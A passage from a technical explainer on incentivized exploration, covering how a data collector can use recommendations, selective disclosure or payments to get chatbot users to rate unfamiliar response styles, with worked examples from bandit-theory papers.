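Even when the test is passed, advice can fail if the users differ from the ones in the model. The best advice leaves people almost indifferent, so a small disagreement about the prior can stop it from working. The table below shows this for the second person in the original two-style example. The first column is the probability that the collector recommends the unfamiliar style when the familiar one is worth 0.9. The last three columns are for users who agree about the familiar style but differ in what they expect from the unfamiliar one.

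| Chance of recommending the unfamiliar style when the familiar one is worth 0.9 | What a user who hears the recommendation expects from the familiar style | Chance of a try if the user expects 0.5 from the unfamiliar style | If they expect 0.45 | If they expect 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same effect as full disclosure) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 30 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
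| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A user who expects 0.45 ignores the most ambitious advice, even when the familiar style is worth only 0.3. The collector would have done better to tell them everything. The cautious 1-in-30 rule therefore looks more sensible, because its advice still works on a user who expects as little as 0.35.

Reluctance to switch has the same effect. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, consider people who won't change their habits for a negligible gain, such as drivers who won't leave their usual route to save a minute. They construct a case in which this reluctance alone makes every scheme fail. In the table, a user who expects 0.5 but wants an improvement of at least 0.05 behaves like one who expects 0.45.

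Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis give a "detail-free" algorithm that depends less on the prior. The collector needs to know which arm people initially prefer and some bounds on their expectations, but not the whole prior. People can hold somewhat different priors, as long as these are compatible with what the collector assumes.

Commitment is harder to secure because the collector gets more data if it recommends the unfamiliar style more often than it promised. Each user sees only one suggestion, so none of them can check. But if users suspect that the collector always recommends the unfamiliar style, they learn nothing from the recommendation and go back to the familiar one. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis assume that people either trust the advice to be BIC or can verify it, perhaps through a third party. A company could publish its rule and let an auditor inspect the logs, though few users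 would read the result.

Assuming that people are rational also excludes some ordinary reactions. Slivkins mentions risk aversion, dislike of being singled out for an experiment, and reluctance to follow a recommendation that comes without reasons.

Finally, users may learn of earlier results from one another. Chakarov and colleagues study what happens when each person has a 50% chance of having privately seen the whole history. The collector does not know who has seen it, so it cannot guarantee exploration with advice that everyone would do best to follow. But it can keep recommending the unfamiliar option until it reaches somebody who has not seen the results, which on average does not take long. In the two-style example, leaks of this kind lower the chance that the second person tries the unfamiliar style under the best advice from just under 0.75 to just under 0.625. If everybody sees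 the history, no message can get people to try the unfamiliar style once the familiar one has proved to be worth 0.9.

If the collector can tell who has seen the results, it can recommend to those people whatever looks best and explore with the others. If it can't, it would help to know roughly what share of users read about other people's experiences before choosing.

### Showing real ratings to small groups

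*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that shows each person genuine ratings from some of the earlier people instead of making recommendations. Before any ratings exist, the platform decides whose ratings each person will see, so it cannot pick out ratings that favour a particular arm.

In the simplest version, the first arrivals form many small focus groups. Each member sees all the earlier ratings from their own group and no others. Everyone who arrives later sees all earlier ratings.

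Users try the unfamiliar style when their group's first ratings of the familiar one happen to be bad. Suppose 60% of users approve of the familiar style. Users who have seen no ratings of a style guess that half of people like it, and they pick the familiar style when undecided. In 40% of the groups, the first member dislikes the response and leaves a thumbs-down, so the second member tries the unfamiliar style. A thousand groups of two would produce about 400 ratings of it. If all users shared a single public history, there would be only one chance of a bad first rating, and a run of good early ratings could keep people from ever trying the unfamiliar style. The method needs this randomness because if one try revealed a style's quality exactly, every group would learn the same thing and make the same choices.

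Users do not have to think about the platform's motives. They also see everything that influenced the people whose ratings they read, so they do not have to guess why those people made their choices. Immorlica and colleagues prove that a user can take such ratings at face value, as if the choices had been fixed in advance. Users may hold different priors, and some may be more optimistic than others.

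The remaining assumptions about behaviour are strict. Once a user has seen enough ratings of an arm, their estimate must lie within 1/(16√*N*) of the average of those *N* ratings, which is about 0.6 percentage points for 100 ratings. A user who has seen no ratings of an arm must give it an estimate of at least one third. This rules out people who are sure in advance that they will hate the unfamiliar style, and they may be the hardest to get data from.

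With *T* people, the total reward lost under the simple version grows roughly as *T* to the power of two thirds. A more elaborate version, with several layers of groups that pass on selected ratings, reduces this to roughly the square root of *T*, which is about the best any bandit algorithm can achieve. For a million users, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors that could be large.

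How well the method works also depends on how many ratings it takes to overcome users' first impressions. When Immorlica and colleagues simulated the focus groups, the method performed acceptably if one or two ratings were enough, but its performance worsened quickly as more were needed.

Isolation is essential at the beginning. If everyone can see what a few early users did, perhaps because they are celebrities, there is a real chance that all later users settle on the worse arm. The simple version still works with smaller leaks, such as friends comparing notes, provided that each group's outside contacts are few and do not overlap with another group's. Delays can also cause trouble, because if several members choose before any ratings appear, they may all pick the familiar style, and their combined ratings can then make that style look too reliable to abandon.

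### People who do not know their place in line

So far, the people receiving advice have known exactly how many others came before them. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis treat this assumption as harmless, because advice that works on people who know their place in the order also works on people who don't. But some advice works only on people who are unsure of their place, because they can be much easier to persuade.

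Take the hopeless case above, where the familiar style is worth 0.55 or 0.65. Suppose 1,000 users arrive, and each thinks they are equally likely to be anywhere in the line. The collector recommends the unfamiliar style to the first user, then recommends whichever style is better to everyone else. A user who is told to try the unfamiliar style might be first, in which case they lose 0.1 on average by following the advice. But it is far more likely that they are a later user and the style has already proved to be worth 0.9, in which case they gain 0.3 on average. They should follow the advice, whereas a user who knew they were first should refuse. Not knowing their place in line makes each user weigh the possible losses and gains as the whole group would.

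*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) turns this effect into a general method. The collector does not need to know the users' priors, which may contradict one another. The method relies on swap regret, a standard measure from machine learning. An algorithm has low swap regret if, averaged over all the rounds in which it recommended a given arm, no other arm would have done much better. This average is close to what users want to know when they could be in any of those rounds, whatever they believe about the arms. It would be much less useful to a user who knew which round they were in. Existing bandit algorithms provide guarantees of this kind, so the collector would not have to design a special one.

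Users must still be unsure enough of their place in line. The range of places a user thinks they could be in has to be well above the square root of the total number of users, which is 1,000 for a million users. Ramalingam and colleagues give the example of a customer who knows their place give or take 500. This much uncertainty seems realistic for a chatbot, since users can know the date without knowing how many people have already received a suggestion. Even early adopters of a new feature could be unsure whether they are the tenth user or the ten-thousandth.

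The method works only if users also believe that the quality of the arms changes slowly, and that each arm has a probability of at least α of beating all the others by a clear margin. Users must expect everyone else to follow the advice, too. As in the standard model, they see only their own recommendation and not the earlier results.

Even then, the guarantee is approximate, because a user might gain a little by ignoring the advice. When the other sources of error are small, this gain is at most roughly the algorithm's average swap regret divided by α. Suppose the average swap regret is 0.01. The limit is then about 0.02 for a user who thinks every style has at least a 50% chance of being the best. If the user gives an unfamiliar style only a 5% chance, the limit rises to about 0.2, which is too much to ignore on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest for users who doubt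 the unfamiliar style, and these are the users a collector most needs to persuade.

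## Estimate how much initial data is needed and whether advice can supply it

Advice depends on results that the user has not seen, so the collector must first gather some. It has to estimate how many ratings of each style would make its later advice credible, and how many users it would have to advise to get those ratings without paying for them. The number of ratings is often modest, but the number of users can range from two to several billion, depending mostly on how firmly people already believe that the unfamiliar style is worse.

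### How many ratings make later advice credible

Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, dates from 1933, and nobody designed it with self-interested users in mind. Sellke and Slivkins prove that its recommendations are nevertheless BIC once the collector has at least *N* ratings of every arm, where

*N* = *C* × (1/*g*²) × ln(1/*q*)

For each ordered pair of arms, we can average over the prior the amount by which the first arm beats the second, counting zero when it loses. The smallest of these averages is *g*. Each arm also has some probability of being the best, and *q* is the smallest of these probabilities. The constant *C* is the same for every problem, but the proof does not give its value.

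Suppose users of the two-style chatbot give noisy thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The unfamiliar style wins by 0.6 in one case out of four, which averages to 0.15 over all four cases. The familiar style wins by 0.8 in one case and by 0.2 in another, for an average of 0.25. The smaller average is *g*, so *g* is 0.15. If ties go to the familiar style, the unfamiliar style is best in one case out of four, so *q* is 0.25. The formula then gives about 62 × *C* ratings of each style.

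The formula comes from comparing the gain from following good advice with the loss from mistaken advice. If the collector knew the true qualities, it would recommend an arm only when that arm was best. This would happen with probability at least *q*, and a person who followed the recommendation would gain at least *g* on average. With a limited number of ratings, the collector sometimes recommends the wrong arm. Sellke and Slivkins show that these mistakes reduce the person's average gain by at most a constant times √(ln(1/*q*)/*N*). The advice is worth following as long as this loss is smaller than *g*, and solving for *N* gives the formula. Halving *g* therefore quadruples the ratings needed, while reducing *q* has much less effect because *q* appears only inside a logarithm.

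This is a poor guide to a budget, since *C* is unknown and the formula has to cover every prior with the same *g* and *q*. Working through one particular prior can give a far smaller number. Take the hopeless case from the previous section, in which the familiar style was worth 0.55 or 0.65 and no advice could get anyone to try the unfamiliar one. Suppose the collector pays one person to try an unfamiliar response and rate it. A thumbs-up raises the probability that this style is worth 0.9 from 50% to 90%, and a thumbs-down lowers it to 10%. Thompson sampling then recommends the unfamiliar style with exactly that probability. A user who hears the recommendation knows that there is a 90% chance that the rating was good, so they expect

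0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756

from the unfamiliar style, compared with 0.6 from the familiar one. A single purchased rating does what no amount of advice could do, whereas the formula gives about 31 × *C* ratings of each style.

The advice also stays credible if the arms' qualities are independent. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, in this case, once Thompson sampling is BIC in one round, it is BIC in every later round. A collector therefore needs to check only the first round in which it uses the algorithm, and can do so by simulating the prior instead of relying on the formula.

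In the original two-style example, the collector does not have to pay for any initial data. The first user picks the familiar style anyway, and that one rating is enough to make Thompson sampling BIC, though only barely. A user who is told "try the unfamiliar style" expects 0.5 from it and 0.4875 from the familiar one. The disagreements about the prior described earlier would be enough to erase such a small advantage. One rating of each style raises the advantage to about 0.27, which is much safer.

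Users need to know that the initial ratings exist and how the collector uses them, but not what they were. The number of ratings needed for each style, *N*, does not depend on how many users come later, but it does grow with the number of styles. If the priors come from a fixed, finite set and advice can get users to try every style, *N* grows at most in proportion to the number of styles. If the priors are Beta distributions, a standard way to describe beliefs about a percentage, *N* grows only with the logarithm of that number, provided that the beliefs are not too strong.

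*Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extends the guarantee to arms whose qualities are related. Its formula has the same form, but it measures an arm's advantage only in the cases where that arm is best. In the two-style example, this raises the smallest advantage from 0.15 to 0.33. The paper also shows that the guarantee depends only on the initial data, so it holds even if some later users ignore the advice. The collector can obtain the initial data by any means, including paying for it.

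Kalvit and colleagues also let the collector show each user a ranking of all the styles instead of a single recommendation. A user who cannot use the top style can then take the next one, without the collector needing to know which users these are. But a ranking takes more data. If users think that each of *K* styles is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1, the number of ratings per style that is enough grows roughly as *K*³ ln *K*. Going from five styles to ten multiplies that number by about eleven.

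### Decide in advance when the first stage ends

Sellke and Slivkins warn that starting Thompson sampling as soon as the collector has enough ratings can ruin the advice, because the timing gives information away. Suppose that when the unfamiliar style does well, the first stage of a collection tests it for longer and then recommends only the familiar style to users 501 to 600. When the unfamiliar style does badly, the first stage ends at user 400 and Thompson sampling begins. If the collector then tells user 550 to try the unfamiliar style, the user works out that it must have done badly, because otherwise the collector would have recommended the familiar one, and refuses.

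The collector can avoid this by fixing the length of the first stage in advance and making it long enough to gather *N* ratings of each style whatever happens. If the collector buys the ratings, it can buy a fixed number before the first user arrives.

The collector needs no initial data if users expect every arm to be equally good and the arms' qualities are independent, because Thompson sampling is then BIC from the first round. The first user is indifferent, so has no reason to reject the advice, and each rating after that makes the recommendations more useful on average. This suggests hiding the styles behind neutral labels, as *Chatbot Arena* hides the names of its models. However, the labels would make the two qualities dependent, since if A is not the familiar style then B must be, and the proof does not cover dependent qualities.

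### How many users it takes to get the data by advice

If the collector cannot buy or assign the first ratings, it has to get them through advice. The hidden exploration described earlier collects them at a slow, constant rate, such as from one user in thirty. Sellke and Slivkins's algorithm, which they call exponential exploration, collects them at an increasing rate.

The algorithm works in phases, each long enough to collect the ratings it needs of one arm. Let *p* be the probability that the collector has already explored the unfamiliar style. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

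1. The collector gathers ratings of the familiar style. If the first few are all bad, trying the unfamiliar style is sensible anyway. The good advice in this unlucky case makes up for a small chance of exploring in the other cases, so *p* starts small but above zero.
2. In each later phase, a collector that has explored the unfamiliar style uses the ratings to give informed advice. Recommendations of the unfamiliar style then yield an average gain of at least λ, counting zero when the collector recommends something else.
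3. A collector that has not yet explored the style does so with just enough probability to add λ*p* to the total.

A user loses at most 1 by following a blind recommendation, because the quality scale has length 1. Extra exploration with probability λ*p* therefore loses the user at most λ*p* on average. Informed advice is worth λ to the user and is available with probability *p*, so its average gain of λ*p* offsets that loss. The probability *p* therefore grows by a factor of 1 + λ in each phase.

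In the two-style example, λ is 0.015 and *p* starts at about 0.6%, so the collector is certain to have explored the unfamiliar style after about 345 phases. If *p* grew by a fixed amount each phase instead of compounding, this would take about 11,000 phases. The algorithm is far more cautious than this easy example requires, but compounding is valuable when *p* starts at one in a million.

How long the best possible scheme would take depends on what users believe. Sellke and Slivkins give a lower bound with a short proof. Nobody who follows BIC advice expects to lose by it, so the gains and losses from trying the unfamiliar style must average at least zero over all users. When that style is worse, at least one user still has to try it, or the collector would have no data. When it is better, at most all *T* users can benefit from it. Therefore

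*T* × (average amount by which the unfamiliar style is better) ≥ (average amount by which it is worse)

where each average counts zero in the other cases. In the two-style example, *T* must be at least 0.25/0.15, or about 1.7, so two users might be enough.

The next table applies this bound to users with firmer beliefs. As before, they expect 0.6 from the familiar style and 0.5 from the unfamiliar one, but their beliefs about each now follow a bell curve. The middle column gives the number of ratings that would justify a belief that firm.

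| Standard deviation of users' beliefs about each style | Ratings that such a belief is worth | Fewest users before advice can guarantee one try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 25 | 7 |
| 0.05 | About 100 | 41 |
| 0.025 | About 400 | About 4,100 |
| 0.0125 | About 1,600 | About 4.4 billion |

Users in the last row are only 0.1 more optimistic about the familiar style, but they are so sure of that belief that evidence favouring the other style almost never arises. Sellke and Slivkins prove that this exponential growth is typical when beliefs are strong.

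One strong belief raises the amount of data needed much less than two do. If users are as sure about the familiar style as in the last row, but only as sure about the unfamiliar one as in the first, the lower bound falls from 4.4 billion to about 300. That is roughly how many consecutive thumbs-down ratings would bring the estimate of the familiar style below 0.5. Sellke and Slivkins show that, with two arms and Beta-distributed beliefs, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the strength of the weaker belief but only polynomially with that of the firmer one.

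Many chatbot users are probably in this better position, because they have read hundreds of ordinary responses and have only a vague idea of what the unfamiliar style is like. But with three or more styles, the exponential growth returns if users have firm beliefs about just two of them. For example, users might be sure that they like plain answers and sure that they like flattering ones less.

The number of arms usually matters less. If the set of possible priors is fixed and every arm could turn out better than the highest prior mean, the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the number of arms. An improved version of the algorithm makes this growth linear. Both styles in our example can be worth 0.9, well above the highest mean of 0.6, so adding similar styles would not be a serious problem.

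It would be hard to persuade users to try a new style that can never be worth more than 0.55. If there are many familiar styles with a mean of 0.6, a user can ignore the advice, pick one of them at random and be almost certain of an expected reward close to 0.6. Advice to try the new style is worth following only if an unusually large share of the familiar styles has turned out badly, and the probability of that falls exponentially as their number grows. A style that appeals to a minority could well have such a low maximum, since quality here is an average over users. Advice that treats all users alike may then be a very poor way to collect the data that would reveal differences in taste.

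### When responses share features

So far, a rating of one style has revealed nothing about any other. But real responses have traits in common, so ratings of a warm, short answer should help a collector predict how much people will like a warm, long one. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) describes each option by *d* numbers, or features, such as its warmth and length. The option's quality is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are unknown.

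Counting the ratings of each option no longer makes sense, because there may be far more options than ratings. What matters is whether the ratings cover every direction in the space of features. Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the features of the responses that people have rated. Sellke's condition is that for every direction *v* of length 1,

(*x*₁ · *v*)² + (*x*₂ · *v*)² + … ≥ γ

Suppose there are two features, warmth and detail. If 100 of the rated responses are purely warm and 100 purely detailed, γ can be as high as 100. If all 200 are equally warm and detailed, γ is zero, because no number of ratings can separate the effect of warmth from that of detail. If 100 are purely warm and the other 100 score 0.8 for warmth and 0.6 for detail, γ is 20. The collector could have reached the same γ with a fifth of the data by choosing the responses better. A collector that buys its ratings and spreads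 them evenly needs about γ × *d* ratings.

Sellke proves that Thompson sampling is BIC once γ is large enough, under two conditions. The users' prior must be uniform over a convex set of possible weights that extends at least a distance *r* from zero in every direction. The options' feature vectors must have length 1 and lie at least ε apart. For ratings that vary around the weighted sum, the required γ is then a constant times *d*⁴/(*r*²ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

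For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a more realistic model makes the probability of a thumbs-up a logistic function of the weighted sum. The requirement then has a factor of *d*³ instead of *d*⁴, but the collector must choose the initial responses in advance, without reacting to the ratings. The collector must also multiply the requirement by the square of the curve's steepest slope and divide it by the fourth power of the shallowest slope. If the weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, these slopes are 0.25 and about 0.197, which multiplies the requirement by about 42.

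The power of *d* is lower because the responses are chosen in advance, and ratings are harder to interpret when earlier ratings influenced which responses people saw. A collector that buys its initial data can easily list all the responses before gathering any ratings. Ignoring the constants, it would need about *d*⁴ ratings, which is 10,000 for ten features and a trillion for a thousand. The theorem is therefore more encouraging for a few deliberately chosen features than for the thousands of numbers that a language model computes about a text.

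The initial ratings do not have to cover the same responses that the collector recommends later. Sellke's proof allows the set of options to change each round, as it does when every user writes a different prompt.

However, when options share features, checking one round is no longer enough. Sellke gives an example with three options whose features are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1.8, 0.6), where users initially expect each feature to have zero weight. Thompson sampling is BIC for the first user, who is indifferent. If the first user tries the first option and this shows that the first feature has a positive weight, the third option looks better on average, because it has more of that feature and users still expect the second to have zero weight. Yet Thompson sampling sometimes recommends the first option, in case the second feature is harmful. Sellke averages over everything the first user might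 have tried and finds that a second user who is told to take the first option does better to take the third.

### Why corners make exploration hard

Sellke's theorem applies once the collector has its initial data. A second example in the same paper shows that getting that data through advice can be much harder when responses share features.

In that example, each response either combines *d* − 1 known features in some way or has only a single new feature. Users expect each known feature to be slightly pleasant but have no idea whether the new one is good or bad. Under the prior, the best combination of known features is worth about 0.125 on average. A response with only the new feature is worth zero on average and at most 0.01 when *d* is 100 or more.

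A user should agree to try the new feature only if the combination of known features has probably turned out to be worth almost nothing. But when many independent features each contribute a little, their total is very unlikely to be far from its average. With 100 features, the probability that the combination is worth less than 0.01 is below one in ten million. As with the firm beliefs above, the rare cases in which the advice is good must make up for the one user who tries the new feature when it is bad. This takes at least exp(Ω(*d*)) rounds, which grows exponentially with the number of features *d* and exceeds 100 million for 100 features. Sellke shows that the exponential growth remains even if users will follow advice that leaves them up to 0.01 worse off.

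A collector that could pay for the data would avoid this difficulty. It could pay people to rate as many responses with the new feature as it needed, and the total would grow only polynomially with *d*. Sellke mentions payment as a practical way around the exponential barrier. This is the clearest case in the theory for buying initial data, because the obstacle is that nobody has a reason to volunteer for the first try, not that the data are scarce or expensive.

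The difficulty comes from the shape of the set of options. In *Geometry Meets Incentives*, Schiffer and Sellke study the same kind of problem but let the collector recommend any point in a *d*-dimensional ball. They give a BIC algorithm that collects the initial data in a number of rounds polynomial in *d*, provided the prior does not rule out too much in any direction.

In Sellke's example, the options form a shape with flat sides and corners, and the best option is at a corner. A little new evidence about the weights usually leaves the same corner best, so users have no reason to choose differently. When the options form a ball, which has no corners, the best option lies in the direction of the expected weights, and any new evidence moves it slightly.

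The algorithm uses these small movements. Suppose there are two features and the collector already knows the weight of the first. It starts with a weak hint about the second, which makes the best recommendation a response with a tiny amount, *h*, of that feature. Ratings of this response reveal a little more about the second weight, so the collector can then justify recommending a response with 2*h* of the feature, and after that one with 4*h*. Twenty doublings increase the amount about a millionfold, and every recommendation is the best available given some of what the collector knows. In *d* dimensions, the first amount may be exponentially small, but the number of doublings needed grows only in proportion to *d*.

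Schiffer and Sellke show that the initial data needed does not have to grow exponentially with the number of features, *d*, but polynomial growth can still be impractical. If the spread of users' beliefs stays the same as features are added, their bound grows roughly as *d*⁹, which is already a billion for ten features, so the result does not provide a practical plan for collecting data.

They expect similar methods to work for other smooth shapes. This suggests a practical difference between giving users a dial and giving them a menu. If a chatbot can make its answers slightly warmer, a collector might move users towards very warm answers in steps that each seem reasonable. If it can only give the ordinary answer or a very warm one, somebody has to make the whole jump at once. But a dial has ends, and a user who already prefers the coldest setting is at a corner.

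### What carries over to pairs of responses

All these theorems assume that a person tries one option and reports how good it was, instead of comparing two. Applying the results to comparisons is an inference, which is safer for some parts of the theory than for others.

The requirement to cover every direction seems to carry over well to pairwise comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same logistic function as Sellke's theorem for thumbs-up ratings. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, the difference between the two responses' features replaces the features of a single response. So a collector needs pairs whose differences together cover every feature it cares about. It is not enough to have some pairs in which both responses are warm and others in which both are cold, because a quality that both responses share cancels out.

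Later advice is less certain to be BIC. Comparisons measure differences in quality, which is all a user needs to choose between two styles. But a user who can leave for another chatbot also cares how good the better style is, and comparisons can't show that both are bad. A collector that plans to advise users with an outside option should probably ask for some absolute ratings too.

Another weak point is that Sellke takes the features as given, while a neural reward model learns its own from the data and may change them as training continues. Pairs that covered every direction at the start may therefore leave gaps later. A collector could instead define a few features itself, such as warmth, hedging and length, and make sure its pairs cover those. The guarantee would then apply at most to what these features capture.

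A single prompt has a limited number of responses. They form a set with corners, like the one in Sellke's example, so the more hopeful result for the ball does not apply directly. A collector relying on advice therefore cannot rule out an exponential barrier, though not every collection necessarily faces one, since the example needs a particular combination of features and beliefs. A collector that assigns pairs to paid raters can ignore corners and needs to worry only about coverage.

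### When varied users explore without being asked

Sometimes the collector needs neither advice nor payment, because users differ enough that someone always wants the unfamiliar option. Researchers study this through the greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that looks best on the evidence so far. Users who can see all the earlier results and choose for themselves behave in much the same way.

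The greedy algorithm can fail badly in the worst case, but *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) shows that small random changes to the options' features prevent such failures. In its model, an adversary chooses the features in each round, and then random noise with standard deviation σ shifts each one slightly. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero over time, at a rate that depends polynomially on 1/σ. The noise represents differences between users. These differences change which option looks best from one person to the next, so the algorithm's choices cover directions they would miss if users were identical.

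Under similar conditions, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that the greedy algorithm does as well as any algorithm could on the same problem, up to logarithmic factors. The collector would then gain very little from deliberate exploration.

Banihashem and colleagues group these results with work by Bastani, Raghavan and others, and call the assumptions behind them very strong. Quality has to be a weighted sum of features, and users' situations have to vary in enough directions. The weighted sum lets the collector apply one user's experience to another. If each style had its own weights, a style that nobody picked would produce no data, however varied the users were.

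Variety among users can even make exploration harder if the collector doesn't know each user's type. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two equally likely states of the world. The table shows what each type of user would get.

| | Familiar option | Unfamiliar option |
|---|---|---|
| First state, type A | 3 | 4 |
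| First state, type B | 2 | 0 |
| Second state, type A | 2 | 0 |
| Second state, type B | 3 | 4 |

At first, both types expect 2.5 from the familiar option and 2 from the unfamiliar one, so everybody picks the familiar option. If the collector knows that a type A user got 3, it can tell that the world is in the first state and can recommend the unfamiliar option to other type A users. If it sees the 3 but not the user's type, it learns nothing, because half of all users get 3 in either state. However many ratings it gathers this way, it never has information that could persuade anyone to try the unfamiliar option. A single rating would have been enough if all users were type A.

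When the collector knows each user's type, adding new types can only increase what it can explore. Immorlica and colleagues show that asking users about their type after the recommendation works just as well in the end, though it may multiply the number of rounds by the number of types. The collector therefore has good reason to record who gave each rating, or at least to ask a few questions afterwards. A thumbs-up that would be informative from someone known to have wanted religious consolation may be useless from an unknown person.

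Without this kind of variety, more initial data only slowly reduces the risk that users who see every rating give up on the better style. Suppose everybody starts with the same *n* ratings of each of two styles and then picks the one with the better average. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the difference in quality is small compared with 1/√*n*, the probability that nobody ever picks the better style again is at least a constant times 1/√*n*. Quadrupling the initial data may therefore only halve the risk. For larger differences, this lower bound falls much faster as *n* grows, but if approval rates differ by only 5 percentage points, the faster fall begins at roughly 400 ratings of each style. Pessimistic users do no better than neutral ones.

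Even a few optimistic users greatly reduce the group's loss. Suppose a share *s* of users judge each style by the highest quality that is still plausible given its ratings, and they treat a wide enough range of qualities as plausible to make failure rare. One part of the group's loss then shrinks exponentially as that range widens, while the other is proportional to 1/*s* but does not grow with the number of users. If one user in a hundred is an optimist, the second part is about a hundred times as large as it would be if everyone were, but a service with millions of users could easily absorb it.

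## Set a payment that buys the missing data

A user who would not try the unfamiliar style for free may try it for money. In the two-style example, a user who knows only the odds expects 0.6 from the familiar style and 0.5 from the unfamiliar one, so a payment worth slightly more than 0.1 to them is enough. A user who has learned that the familiar style is worth 0.9 gives up an expected 0.4 and needs slightly more than that. If users do not see the results of one another's tries, a hundred tries cost about 10 units in the first case and about 40 in the second. If one unit, the difference between the bottom and the top of the quality scale, is worth $2 to a user, those costs are about $20 and $80.

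Buying the tries before users have learned anything is cheaper on average. Suppose the first user's result for the familiar style becomes public. The result is equally likely to be 0.3, in which case the next user tries the unfamiliar style without payment, or 0.9, in which case the next user wants 0.4. The average price of a try is then 0.2, twice the price before the result was public. News about the styles can widen or narrow the gap between them, and these changes cancel out on average, but the collector saves nothing more once the price reaches zero.

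Publishing the results of paid tries has the same effect. If users know only the odds for the familiar style and the first paid try shows that the unfamiliar one is worth 0.1, every later user wants a payment of 0.5 to try it. If it is worth 0.9, they all try it without payment. A hundred tries would then cost about 25 units on average instead of 10.

### What users can infer from an offer

A collector that keeps its results private may be tempted to pay only when it has to. Suppose it alone knows the first user's result. If the familiar style is worth 0.3, the collector shows the next user this result and pays nothing. If the familiar style is worth 0.9, the collector hides the result and offers 0.11. A user who knows how the collector behaves can work out from the offer that the familiar style is worth 0.9, and will refuse anything below 0.4.

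If the collector instead offers 0.11 whatever it has seen, the user learns nothing from the offer and accepts. Any scheme that guarantees a try from this user must cost at least 0.1 on average, because the user can always ignore the collector and expect 0.6 from the familiar style, compared with 0.5 from the unfamiliar one. Adding advice does not reduce this minimum. The best advice described earlier persuades the second user without payment in just under three quarters of cases. In the remaining quarter, the familiar style is worth 0.9 and the user must be paid 0.4 to try the other, which again averages 0.1 across all cases.

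Adjusting the price in response to earlier ratings of the unfamiliar style causes a similar problem, because a user who sees the price rise may conclude that earlier users disliked the style. It therefore seems best for the collector to fix the price and the number of paid tries in advance, for the same reason that it should fix the length of its first stage.

### Why payment works where advice cannot

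The case in which the familiar style was worth 0.55 or 0.65 failed the test of pairwise non-dominance, because no news about that style could be bad enough to make a user try the unfamiliar one. A payment can still work in this case because it adds directly to what the user expects from the unfamiliar style. A payment of 0.11 is enough for a user who knows only the odds, and 0.16 is enough even for one who knows that the familiar style is worth 0.65.

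The price of a single try also does not depend on how firmly users hold their beliefs. In the earlier table based on the lower bound of Sellke and Slivkins, firmer beliefs raised the number of users needed to get one try through advice alone from 7 to about 4.4 billion. But users in every row expected 0.6 from one style and 0.5 from the other, so each of them would try the unfamiliar style for a payment of slightly more than 0.1. Firm beliefs still raise the total cost, because the collector needs more ratings before its later advice is credible.

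### How much a budget can achieve

The collector may also want to know how much the users as a group gain from its spending. Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out the exact trade-off for the worst case. In their model everyone sees all the earlier results, so an offer gives nothing away. Each user picks the arm with the highest sum of expected reward and payment. Later rewards and payments count for less, by a factor γ per round, which has the same effect as a collection that ends with probability 1 − γ after each round. (This γ has nothing to do with the measure of coverage in the previous section.)

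Let OPT be the total expected reward if the collector could choose every arm itself. The collector wants to guarantee the users a share ρ of OPT while paying out at most a share *b* of OPT. It can do this for every problem of this kind if

√*b* + √(1 − ρ) > √γ

If the left side is smaller than √γ, it cannot in some problems. The table shows the budget this requires, as a share of OPT.

| Share of OPT that users are guaranteed | Budget if γ = 0.8 | Budget if γ = 0.9 | Budget if γ = 0.99 |
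|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 90% | 33% | 40% | 46% |

With no budget, the guarantee is only 1 − γ, or 1% in the last column, so the first few per cent of payment raise it the most. Concialdi (2015), in the University of Southern California article *Risky Business*, reported that payments of 20% could guarantee customers 80% satisfaction. According to the formula, this holds only if γ is below 0.8, or about five rounds of collection. A longer collection needs payments of up to about 31% for the same guarantee.

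The method behind the guarantee is simple. In each round the collector tosses a coin, possibly a biased one, to decide whether to let the user choose freely or to pay them enough to pick the arm that an optimal explorer would pick. Say the best-looking arm has an expected reward of *x* and the explorer's arm has one of *y*. A free choice yields *x*. A paid one yields *y* and costs *x* − *y*, leaving 2*y* − *x*. With a fair coin, the average of the two is

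½*x* + ½(2*y* − *x*) = *y*

On average, then, each round is worth as much after payments as a round of optimal exploration without them. But exploration takes twice as long, which reduces the guaranteed reward minus payments to a share 1 − γ/2 of OPT. A payment smaller than *x* − *y* would not persuade a rater to explore, so a few sufficient offers are better than many small ones.

In the worst case, there is one familiar option of known, moderate value and an endless supply of untried ones, of which almost all are worthless and a very few are superb. The collector pays for each failed try and learns nothing from it about the next option. Choosing between a handful of styles is much easier. In the earlier example, where the familiar style was certain to be worth 0.6, a single payment of 0.1 gave each later user an extra 0.15 on average, so a thousand later users would gain about 150 units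 in total.

Frazier and colleagues count only the reward that users receive. Someone collecting data to train a reward model also wants to know which responses people dislike, so they may reasonably pay raters to try responses that the optimal explorer would skip.

### People who value money differently

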